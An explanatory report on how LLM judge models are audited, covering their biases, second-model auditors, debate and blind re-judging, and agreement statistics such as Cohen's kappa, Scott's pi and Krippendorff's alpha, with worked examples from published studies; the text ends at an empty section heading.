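# Auditing judge models: second-model checks and agreement with human raters

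## What is a judge model, and what does it mean to audit one?

A judge model is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Its prompt contains the text to grade, the criterion (such as accuracy or harmfulness) and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. The judge returns a verdict, often with a written reason. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Auditing a judge means finding out how often its verdicts are wrong, and in which direction.

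*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of those verdicts into measuring how well a model performs, improving a model during training, and labelling or generating data. Safety tests use judges too. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on requests for disallowed content, language models graded each answer against company policy. A published safety score therefore depends partly on its grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, partly because graders change over time.

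### How judges displaced human graders

Human raters were the standard for judging open-ended text, where no single answer is correct, and for many purposes they still are, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an output by its overlap with a reference text, which is little use for a travel essay because a good one may look nothing like the reference. A language model can read the essay and apply a criterion to it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a cost of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 US cents per comparison for two of the stronger set-ups tested. For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges within five weeks.

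*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic test of the method. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, on tasks from roleplay to mathematics, and six chatbots answered them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%.

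Those percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, which together make up more than a third of the votes. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agreed with human raters about as often as a second human did, but the humans often disagreed with each other on this task. The study focused on helpfulness and largely left out safety, so it gave little support to the later use of judge models to grade safety.

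### Three verdict formats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to secretly read a partner's private messages. The chatbot replies that this may be illegal, then describes a kind of monitoring app and how to hide it. A judge model asked whether this reply is harmful can respond in three formats.

A judge model can return a label. The judge prompt in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) allows only SAFE or HARMFUL, and reserves HARMFUL for answers with usable information that materially helps a harmful request. Under that rule, the label should be HARMFUL because of the advice on hiding the app, even though the answer includes a legal warning.

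A judge model can return a score. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), the judge rates danger from 0 to 3, where 1 means minor concerning elements and 2 means harmful advice. The monitoring-app answer would probably get a 2. The study counts every answer scoring 2 or more as dangerous, which turns the score into a label. A stricter analyst could set the cutoff at 1 and report a higher danger rate from the same scores. Some studies use both formats. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, each judge gives a two-way label and a rating from 1 to 9.

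The judge can also return a pairwise preference, which means it compares the answer with a second one and names the better of the two or declares a tie. If the second answer declines and suggests talking to the partner, the judge should pick it. But a preference is only relative, so a harmful answer can win if the other is harmful too. Comparing every pair also quickly becomes more work as chatbots are added, with 15 match-ups for six chatbots and 190 for twenty. Scoring each answer alone avoids these match-ups, though Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes.

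Many prompts also instruct the judge to give a reason. For example, the prompt in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has the judge write an explanation before giving a numerical rating of how malicious a user's request is. An auditor can then inspect the explanation as well as the rating.

### Known biases

Order bias, or position bias, is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines own-style bias, usually called self-preference, as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Formatting bias is a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Judges that grade one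 answer at a time can also be lenient. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found this on trivia questions, where the judges struggled with under-specified answers.

Order bias has shrunk a good deal. In 2023, on a hard test with very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so for 24%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100, beyond chance, for two judges from 2024, and 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026.

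Length bias is harder to measure because the result depends on the test. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict and found a correlation of 0.0025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 0.011 for every judge. Soumik instead padded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, so that the right verdict was a tie. On those pairs, the same Gemini model chose the padded answer 40 percentage points more often than the original. The two results are compatible because ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which may hide a bias toward padding. A developer who trains a chatbot against such a judge could still end up with a wordy chatbot.

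Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of five judges favoured the formatted version, by margins of 40 to 76 points. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. Self-preference has been the hardest effect to isolate. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but they had too little data to rule out other explanations. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text gave their own outputs better scores.

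### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with what scores mean, separates reliability from validity. A judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict when it grades the same item again, and valid if its verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error. For example, if a judge consistently favours the first answer, an auditor can't detect that bias by running the judge again on the same items.

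Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of a possible 1, the highest they measured, but also the worst order bias of all 21 judges. When it judged pairs in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, whereas with an unbiased judge each position would win half the time.

A judge can pass most of the bias tests above and still fail to change its verdict when the substance of what it is judging changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the substance, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. When set to comparable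 levels of stability, the judges kept their verdicts for 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed them, but changed their verdicts for only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

### What a verdict can be checked against

Testing a judge's validity requires a reference label, an answer from outside the judge to compare with its verdict. Human raters or an objective test can supply one. A second model can also give an opinion, but much of the debate is about whether that opinion counts as a reference.

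Human labels show whether the judge classifies answers as people would. For a category like harmfulness, which people define, no evidence is more direct. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and had a human annotator label 185 of the answers without seeing its verdicts. It also had GPT-4o, a model from a different company, regrade 250 answers. If the human disagrees with Claude about the monitoring app, that is evidence that Claude misjudged it, whereas a disagreement between Claude and GPT-4o doesn't show which of them is wrong. Human raters also make mistakes and disagree among themselves, so their labels are not conclusive.

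Objective tests, such as running a program or checking the answer to a mathematics problem, can expose a judge that fell for a persuasive wrong answer, even one that might have fooled human raters too. *JudgeBench* (2024) applies this idea to hard pairs of answers. In 2024, a judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 57% of the time, little better than chance. Judges have since improved a lot. On the same benchmark, with a different prompt and scoring rule, Norman and colleagues measured 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their 21 judges scored between 65% and 96% on this benchmark, but all agreed with the human preferences in MT-Bench between 79% and 85% of the time. A judge can therefore match its rivals in agreement with human preferences and still be far worse at recognising a correct answer. The monitoring-app question cannot be checked by running a program.

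This report calls the second model an auditor; many papers call it a meta-judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes the two models by their inputs. The judge receives the prompt and the answers. The auditor also receives the judge's evaluation, which it validates, corrects or criticises. It can check every item at little cost, and can detect a reason that contradicts the judge's verdict or a criterion the judge ignored. Its approval is harder to interpret, because two models that agree may both be right or may both make the same mistake. Silva and colleagues list shared biases among the unsolved problems.

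### Reading the errors from a table of counts

Once there are reference labels, the first step is to count how often the judge agrees with them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label chatbot answers safe or unsafe. To check the judge, the researchers drew 100 answers it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. Two of them labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The judge differed from the final labels on 14 answers, calling 13 unsafe answers safe and one safe answer unsafe. Those totals determine every cell of the table below, called a confusion matrix.

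| | Humans: harmful | Humans: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 99 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 100 |
| Judge: safe | 13 (false negatives) | 87 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

"Positive" means that an item belongs to the category the judge is looking for, in this case harmful answers. Five rates come straight from the counts:

- Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all items on which judge and humans match: (99 + 87) / 200 = 93%.
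- Precision is the share of the judge's alarms that are correct: 99 / 100 = 99%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches: 99 / 112 = 88.4%.
- Specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes: 87 / 88 = 98.9%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 93.4%. It takes no account of the true negatives.

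Raw agreement doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, but a benchmark score shifts when errors in one direction outnumber those in the other. The judge called 50% of these answers harmful and the humans 56%. The gap is 6 points because, out of 200 answers, the judge passed 13 that the humans called harmful and flagged 1 that they did not. Small judges can err the other way. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, human annotators found 15% of answers dangerous, while two judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, flagged 41% and 55%. Such one-sided errors explain how Thakur and colleagues could find judges with high raw agreement whose scores for a model were 10 to 20 points away from the human score.

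The researchers drew half of the 200 answers from those the judge had flagged as harmful and half from those it had passed. The 99% precision therefore holds for the whole pool of answers, as does the finding that 13% of passed answers were harmful. The 88.4% recall does not, unless the judge flagged about half of the pool. If it flagged only 100 answers out of 1,000, it would be right about 99 of them but would miss 117 harmful answers, which is 13% of the 900 it passed. Recall would be 99 / 216, or 46%, and the true rate of harmful answers would be 21.6% rather than the judge's 10%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes its harmful-response rates as mild underestimates, which is fair when the judge flags half of a model's answers but much less so when it flags few.

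## How does a second model check a judge's verdicts, and does it catch mistakes?

In experiments, auditor models catch some of a judge's mistakes, but the most impressive result looks weaker when examined closely, and some ways of using an auditor make the verdicts worse. Whether an auditor helps depends largely on what it receives and what happens to the verdicts it rejects.

Suppose the judge labels the monitoring-app answer SAFE and explains that the answer warns the user about the law. A developer can have a model check for this mistake in several ways.

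| Design | What the auditor receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scoring | The question, the answer, the judge's verdict and reason, and a list of criteria | A score for the verdict; only verdicts above a threshold count |
| Self-review | The question, the answer and its own first verdict | A confirmed or revised verdict |
| Verdict comparison | The question, the answer, two verdicts on that answer and the judge's scoring rules | The better of the two verdicts |
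| Selecting or merging | The question, the answers and the verdicts of several judges | One of those verdicts, or a new one based on them |
| Debate | The question and the answers, then the other models' verdicts and reasons | A verdict that it can revise in each round |
| Blind re-judging | The question and the answer, without any verdict | Its own verdict; a human settles disagreements |

In every design except the last, the auditor reads an earlier verdict at some point. It can then detect that the legal warning doesn't cancel out the advice on hiding the app, but the judge's reason may also sway its verdict. A blind auditor avoids that risk, but it can't report what was wrong with a reason it never reads.

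### Scoring verdicts and keeping the best

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) had auditors score each verdict from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. GPT-4 expanded a basic human-written list of criteria into detailed descriptions and gave each criterion a weight. Accuracy and logical soundness count for 20% each, completeness and relevance to context for 15% each, and fairness, clarity of explanation and "impactfulness" for 10% each. The researchers kept a verdict if its weighted average score was above 4.5.

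With these weights, a verdict that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 on everything else averages 4.6 and passes. If it scores 2 for accuracy, it averages 4.4 and fails. A verdict with a doubtful label can therefore pass if its explanation is clear and thorough.

The test used 350 verdicts by GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, where each pair of answers has an objectively correct choice. The researchers measured precision, the share of verdicts kept after the audit that were correct. As a baseline, GPT-4o-mini audited its own verdicts with a one-sentence rubric and a single overall score. In the most successful set-up, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the verdicts separately on the seven criteria and then voted. Keeping a verdict required a majority, so both models had to approve it.

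| Category (number of verdicts) | All verdicts | Kept by the same-model auditor | Kept by the two-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (154) | 62.3% | 73.7% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning (98) | 52.0% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Mathematics (56) | 78.6% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Coding (42) | 59.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Overall | 61.7% | 68.9% | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues report that precision rose from 61.7% to 77.3%, but they don't report the share of verdicts kept, and a filter can reach high precision by keeping only the easiest cases. The percentages limit what that share could be, because they must come from whole numbers of verdicts. In the knowledge category, 96 of the 154 verdicts were correct, so a precision of 79.07% means the vote kept either 43 verdicts, 34 of them correct, or 86 verdicts, 68 of them correct. The same reasoning for all four categories shows that the vote kept between 68 and 234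 of the 350 verdicts, so it discarded at least 116, or about a third.

The share of verdicts kept determines how the auditor can be used. Suppose that someone reversed every discarded verdict in the knowledge category, treating each as a choice between two answers. If the vote kept 86 verdicts, then 40 of the 68 it discarded were wrong, and reversing them all would raise the judge's accuracy from 62% to 70%. If it kept 43, then 62 of the 111 it discarded were correct, and reversing them all would lower the accuracy to 54%. The published precision is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether the auditor could correct the judge's verdicts or only filter them. Filtering is enough for building a training set, which is one of the uses Li and colleagues have in mind, but it is less useful for a benchmark, which needs a grade for every answer.

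Even without knowing what share of verdicts a vote kept, we can calculate how many times more likely it was to keep a correct verdict than a wrong one. This ratio is the odds that a kept verdict is correct divided by the odds that any verdict is correct. For the two-model vote on knowledge questions, it is (34/9) / (96/58), or about 2.3. It is about 2.1 for reasoning and 4.1 for coding, though in coding the vote kept at most 28 verdicts and possibly as few as 7. In mathematics it is only 1.1, so the vote did hardly better there than discarding verdicts at random.

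The same-model auditor did worse than random in mathematics. Precision fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, which means the verdicts it discarded were correct more often than the ones it kept. It kept at most 42 verdicts, so the drop could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that a model can recognise its own mathematical mistakes.

The overall figures are averages of the four categories, weighted by the number of questions each had before filtering, so they aren't the precision of the verdicts a user would end up with. This matters little for the two-model vote, since the counts that fit the percentages put the pooled precision between 74% and 80%. A bigger concern is that Li and colleagues picked the two auditors because they had done best on the same 350 verdicts, which probably inflates the result.

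How strictly the auditor grades seems to matter a great deal. When a single auditor only marked each verdict as correct or wrong, precision was between 61.6% and 63.4%, depending on the auditor, compared with 61.7% without an audit. The auditor's ability matters too. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave correct verdicts on 50.3% of the same questions. Precision rose only to 51.8% when it audited itself, but to 67.8% when GPT-4o was the auditor.

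Revising verdicts is harder than filtering them, because the auditor has to replace a bad verdict with a better one. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had six models each review their own first verdict, and nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1, even though the second call was meant to improve the verdicts. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, also returned many more verdicts in an unusable format when the items were complex.

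### Comparing two verdicts on the same answer

An auditor may find it easier to say which of two verdicts is better than to score one alone. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, used such comparisons to train a judge. One model, Llama 3 8B, played every role. It wrote seven answers to each prompt and then, as the judge, gave each answer 11 separate scores out of 5. An answer's scores varied because the model's output is partly random. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model, now as the auditor, compare the verdicts on it in pairs.

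One verdict might give the monitoring-app answer 4 points because it is complete, while another gives it 1 point because it helps with spying. The auditor receives both verdicts, along with the question, the answer and the scoring rules. It explains which verdict applies the rules more accurately and picks that one.

Auditors can have order bias just as judges can, so the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped. They also weighted each win by the share of all wins that went to the other position. If verdicts shown first won 60 of 100 comparisons, a win for a verdict shown first would count 0.4 and a win for one shown second would count 0.6. A verdict that wins in both orders therefore earns a full point. If the auditor picks whichever verdict comes first, each of the two earns 0.4 and neither gains an advantage.

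An Elo calculation, best known for ranking chess players, then uses these points to give each verdict a rating. It chooses the ratings so that the differences between them fit the results as well as possible. If verdict m has rating a and verdict n has rating b, the estimated probability that m beats n is e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. The ratings produce a single ranking even when some comparisons contradict each other. The highest- and lowest-rated verdicts are then used as a pair to train the judge, making it more likely to produce verdicts like the higher-rated one and less likely to produce verdicts like the lower-rated one.

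After four rounds of training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge, and these figures are corrected for answer length. The researchers also trained a model on its own scores without training it as a judge, and that model reached 35.5%, so the auditor accounts for about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain.

There is less evidence that the verdicts improved. On 170 fixed pairs of answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after the fourth round, a difference of two or three pairs. After training without the auditor, agreement fell to 53.0%. On pairs that each model had selected by its own scores, the two training methods ended with almost the same agreement, 64.5% with the auditor and 64.4% without. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through later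 rounds.

The auditor also developed strong biases. It preferred longer verdicts, so the researchers removed training pairs in which the winning verdict was too long. It chose the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its preference for whichever verdict came first rose from 44% to 68%, and to 88% when both verdicts gave the same score. The judge learned from these choices, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

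An auditor that nearly always endorses the higher score has more or less stopped checking. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the lack of further progress in the third round partly to order bias, which swapping and weighting had not solved.

### Pooling verdicts, or letting models debate them

An auditor can also work with the verdicts of several judges. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested one version in which the auditor selects the best verdict and another in which it reads them all and writes its own. The researchers shuffled the verdicts so that the auditor couldn't favour a particular judge because of its place in the list.

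The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. They swapped the two answers, padded one of them, added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one answer, or told the models to reason through the task first. If 79 of 100 verdicts stay the same after a change, the consistency is 0.79. Consistency measures resistance to bias rather than correctness.

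Overall, consistency was slightly lower with auditors than with a single judge, typically by less than 2 percentage points. The main exception was order bias, where larger pools of judges helped. With GPT-4o-mini as the auditor and a pool of four judges, consistency under swapping rose from 0.793 to 0.854 on one of the two datasets. On the same dataset, consistency under padding fell from 0.789 to 0.768. Pools of only two judges generally did worse than a single judge.

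The auditors may have struggled partly because they received the altered prompts too, so a sentence about what most people prefer could sway them as well as the judges. Ma and colleagues also added a judge whose architecture they had modified to remove order bias. This barely improved the final verdicts. When the auditor had to select from the pool, it didn't favor the unbiased judge, apparently because it couldn't identify which verdict was free of the bias.

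Debate had a clearer, negative effect. In the debates that Ma and colleagues ran, a judge gave its verdict, a critic model responded, and the judge could then change its mind. Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of models. When DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, debated a copy of itself, its consistency under swapped answer order fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Two more rounds did not reverse the drop. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may have led judges to give up sound verdicts, so a less adversarial debate might do less harm.

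An earlier, more optimistic study, *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024), introduced ScaleEval. In this method, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo first judge a pair of answers separately. Each is then given the others' verdicts and reasons, and can keep or change its own verdict. If the models still disagree after the last round, a human reads their arguments and decides.

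The researchers checked the results against human experts' choices in 12 sets of 30 comparisons. ScaleEval agreed with the experts on 60% to 87% of the comparisons in a set, and GPT-4 Turbo alone on 53% to 77%. ScaleEval did better in 11 of the 12 sets, but some of its advantage may come from the human who settled the deadlocks. Chern and colleagues compared the debate with single models, not with a simple vote among the three, so the result doesn't show that the discussion itself helped.

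Li and colleagues compared separate voting with discussion when they audited the JudgeBench verdicts. With the same two auditors, precision was 77.3% when they voted separately and 72.6% when they discussed the verdict first. Adding another model to summarise the discussion lowered precision to 65.4%. The researchers suggest that the auditors' opinions converge as they talk, and that the differences between them are valuable on very hard questions. Voting separately also takes less compute, since each auditor runs only once.

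ScaleEval also has a problem when its results are used to rate a judge that took part in its debates, because the judge is partly being compared with itself. Chern and colleagues rated four judges this way and found that GPT-4 Turbo was the best, with an average agreement of 78%, but GPT-4 Turbo had taken part in the debates.

### Does the second model have to be a different one?

An auditor that is a different model from the judge is often also more capable, so it is hard to tell whether the difference or the capability helps. Song (2026) studied this question for reviews of code and documents in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. The results apply to auditors of verdicts only by analogy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. The same Claude model and three models from OpenAI and Google looked for the 150 errors in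 900 review sessions. Song excluded 44 sessions that had failed or had doubtful records.

In the main comparison, a Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of the errors and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7% of the total. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than the two Claude reviews, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 22.

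The advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 145 errors for which every session had worked. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

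The 14-point difference may also be too large. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, partly by looking for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors. Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Both pairings did well in the run behind the headline figures. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

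A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. Roughly 70% of the errors Claude and GPT-5.4 reported didn't match a planted one, although some may have been real. Song also reanalysed an older dataset that is closer to auditing, in which models only had to say whether a response contained a mistake. The mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses in that dataset than two reviews by the same model, which is well within the margin of error. In each part of the data where the mixed pair caught more mistakes, it also raised more false alarms. The models in that dataset date from early 2024, so newer ones might do better.

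When Claude reviewed a text a second time in the same conversation, its average F1 was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for one review in a fresh session. This was the only one of nine set-ups that differed significantly from the fresh session. A model that audits its own verdicts should probably do so in a new conversation.

### Blind re-judging, with humans settling the disagreements

Silva and colleagues conclude from their survey that stacking models mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth. Blind re-judging instead uses a second model to give an independent verdict and brings in a human where the two verdicts differ.

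Pall (2026) used this design in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* to check the grading of 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation. A simple program first compared each answer with a reference text. Such programs can fail a correct answer because of its format, for instance when the currency symbol is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash then regraded 874 of the answers that the program had failed and accepted 685.

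The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the 12 models under test, so Pall had a second model grade the answers too. This was phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to any of the 12. Each judge received the question, the reference and the answer, but not the other's verdict. They agreed on 698 of the 874 answers, or 79.9%. Both accepted most answers, so they would have agreed roughly 70% of the time even if they had accepted answers at random at about the same rates.

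Pall then settled 238 items by hand, including 174 answers on which the two judges disagreed. Pall sided with Gemini on 99 of these (56.9%) and with phi4-mini on 75 (43.1%). The gap was widest for calculations, where Pall sided with Gemini in 44 of 68 disputes. Two outsiders who didn't know either judge's verdicts reviewed 62 of the disputed answers and were more evenly split, with one siding with Gemini on 52% and the other on 53%.

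The disagreements were therefore worth having a human check, but they gave little indication of which judge was right. If phi4-mini had overruled Gemini on the 174 disputed answers, mistakes among them would have risen from 75 to 99. Automatic overruling can also distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last of the 12 models according to the program, but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either the program or phi4-mini accepted it. Phi4-mini had accepted 10 of this model's 14 disputed answers, and Pall judged 7 of those 10 to be wrong.

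The main advantage of this design is that a person has to read only about a fifth of the answers. That works if the judges are usually right when they agree. To test this, Pall also checked 64 control items and found the existing grade correct on 57 (89.1%). But only 24 of the controls had verdicts from both judges, and the results by group imply that Pall overruled the judges on 4 of those (17%).

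Pall describes the 24 answers in the control sample as ones that both judges had marked wrong. But at least 509 of the 698 verdicts on which the judges agreed were acceptances. If Gemini and phi4-mini both accepted a wrong answer, it was not sent to a human as a disagreement, and the control sample did not cover such answers either.

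## Which statistics measure agreement between a judge and human raters?

Researchers usually report percent agreement or Cohen's kappa when a judge returns labels, and often a correlation when it returns scores. The choice matters because the same verdicts can look good on one measure and mediocre on another. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and several models rate summaries of employee survey comments from 1 to 3 for how well their parts fitted together. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave the same rating as the humans 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was 0.41 and Spearman's correlation was 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 when the researchers treated the ratings as an ordered scale and 0.42 when they treated them as unrelated labels. The measures differ in what they count as a disagreement and in how much agreement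 they attribute to chance.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, also called raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If humans label 90% of answers safe, a judge that labels 90% of answers safe at random will agree with them 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

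κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is percent agreement written as a fraction, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate p_e, the judge's rate of using each label is multiplied by the human's rate, and the products are added up. The result is the average agreement if the judge's verdicts were randomly shuffled among the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

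In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the judge labeled 100 of 200 answers harmful, the humans labeled 112 harmful, and they agreed on 186. Observed agreement (p_o) is therefore 0.93, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86. The judge thus achieved 86% of the possible improvement over chance. In the survey study, 79% agreement with a kappa of 0.41 implies chance agreement of about 64%, presumably because most summaries got the same rating.

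Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs, and it weights every disagreement equally. It can also give a generous score to a judge whose standards differ from the humans'. Suppose humans call 50 of 100 answers harmful, and a lenient judge flags 20 of those and no others. They agree on 70 answers, p_e is 0.50, and kappa is 0.40. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, has the same form but calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels. Of the 200 labels, 35% are "harmful", so p_e is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and pi is 0.34. Pi is lower because its baseline assumes that both raters call answers harmful at the same rate, so the judge's leniency lowers the score.

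### Several raters and missing labels

Kappa and pi compare two raters who have both labelled every item. A validation set often has three or more human raters, each of whom labelled only some of the items. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more raters, but it needs the same number of labels for each item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item. D_e is the average disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. For unordered labels, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ.

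Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains how to handle missing labels. An item with m labels contributes every possible pair of them, and each pair gets a weight of 1 / (m − 1), so that an item counts in proportion to its number of labels. An item with only one label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. In his example, four observers labelled 12 items and left 7 of the 48 possible labels blank. One of the remaining 41 was the only label on its item, which left 40 usable labels and an alpha of 0.743.

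With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction. It approximates Cohen's kappa only when the two raters use each label about equally often, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language researchers, equates the two. On the 200 safety labels above, kappa, pi and alpha are all 0.86.

Alpha measures agreement across a whole group of raters, so it can hide a bad judge. Suppose three humans always agree and label half the answers harmful, while a judge labels each answer by coin flip. Of the six pairs of raters, the three human pairs never disagree and the three pairs with the judge disagree half the time. Observed disagreement (D_o) is therefore 0.25, expected disagreement (D_e) is 0.50, and alpha for all four raters is 0.50, even though the judge's labels are random. An auditor should compare the judge with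 the humans directly, or at least calculate alpha with and without the judge.

### How much difference the correction makes

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested whether correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs were given the correct answers to 400 trivia questions and judged nine models' answers against them. People found the task easy, and each of three human raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

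Nearly all the judges had high percent agreement with humans, which made them hard to tell apart. Scott's pi separated them much better. The small Llama 3 8B agreed with humans on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, had a pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the humans. Pi also predicted the judges' scores better than percent agreement did. When pi was above 0.80, a judge's score for a model was within about 5 points of the human score.

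Percent agreement limits how far a judge can misstate a model's score. A judge that agrees with humans on 90% of a model's answers can be off by at most 10 points, and only if all its mistakes go in the same direction. Thakur and colleagues report gaps of more than 10 points for judges with over 90% agreement. This is impossible if both figures come from the same set of answers, so the agreement figures may be averages over several models.

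The first version of the study used Cohen's kappa. The researchers later switched to Scott's pi because kappa partly adjusts away differences in how often two raters use a label, which are part of what they wanted to measure. However, the formula their appendix gives for pi is the one for kappa, so it is unclear which they calculated. The choice makes little difference for judges that use the labels about as often as humans do.

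Norman and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in 2026 with 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its percent agreement, and 85% agreement typically went with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance can't explain the whole gap, although the researchers attribute all of it to chance. An MT-Bench verdict can be a win for either answer or a tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The study's percent agreement leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, but its kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement across all three verdicts, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Roughly half of the gap may come from ties.

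### When harmful answers are rare

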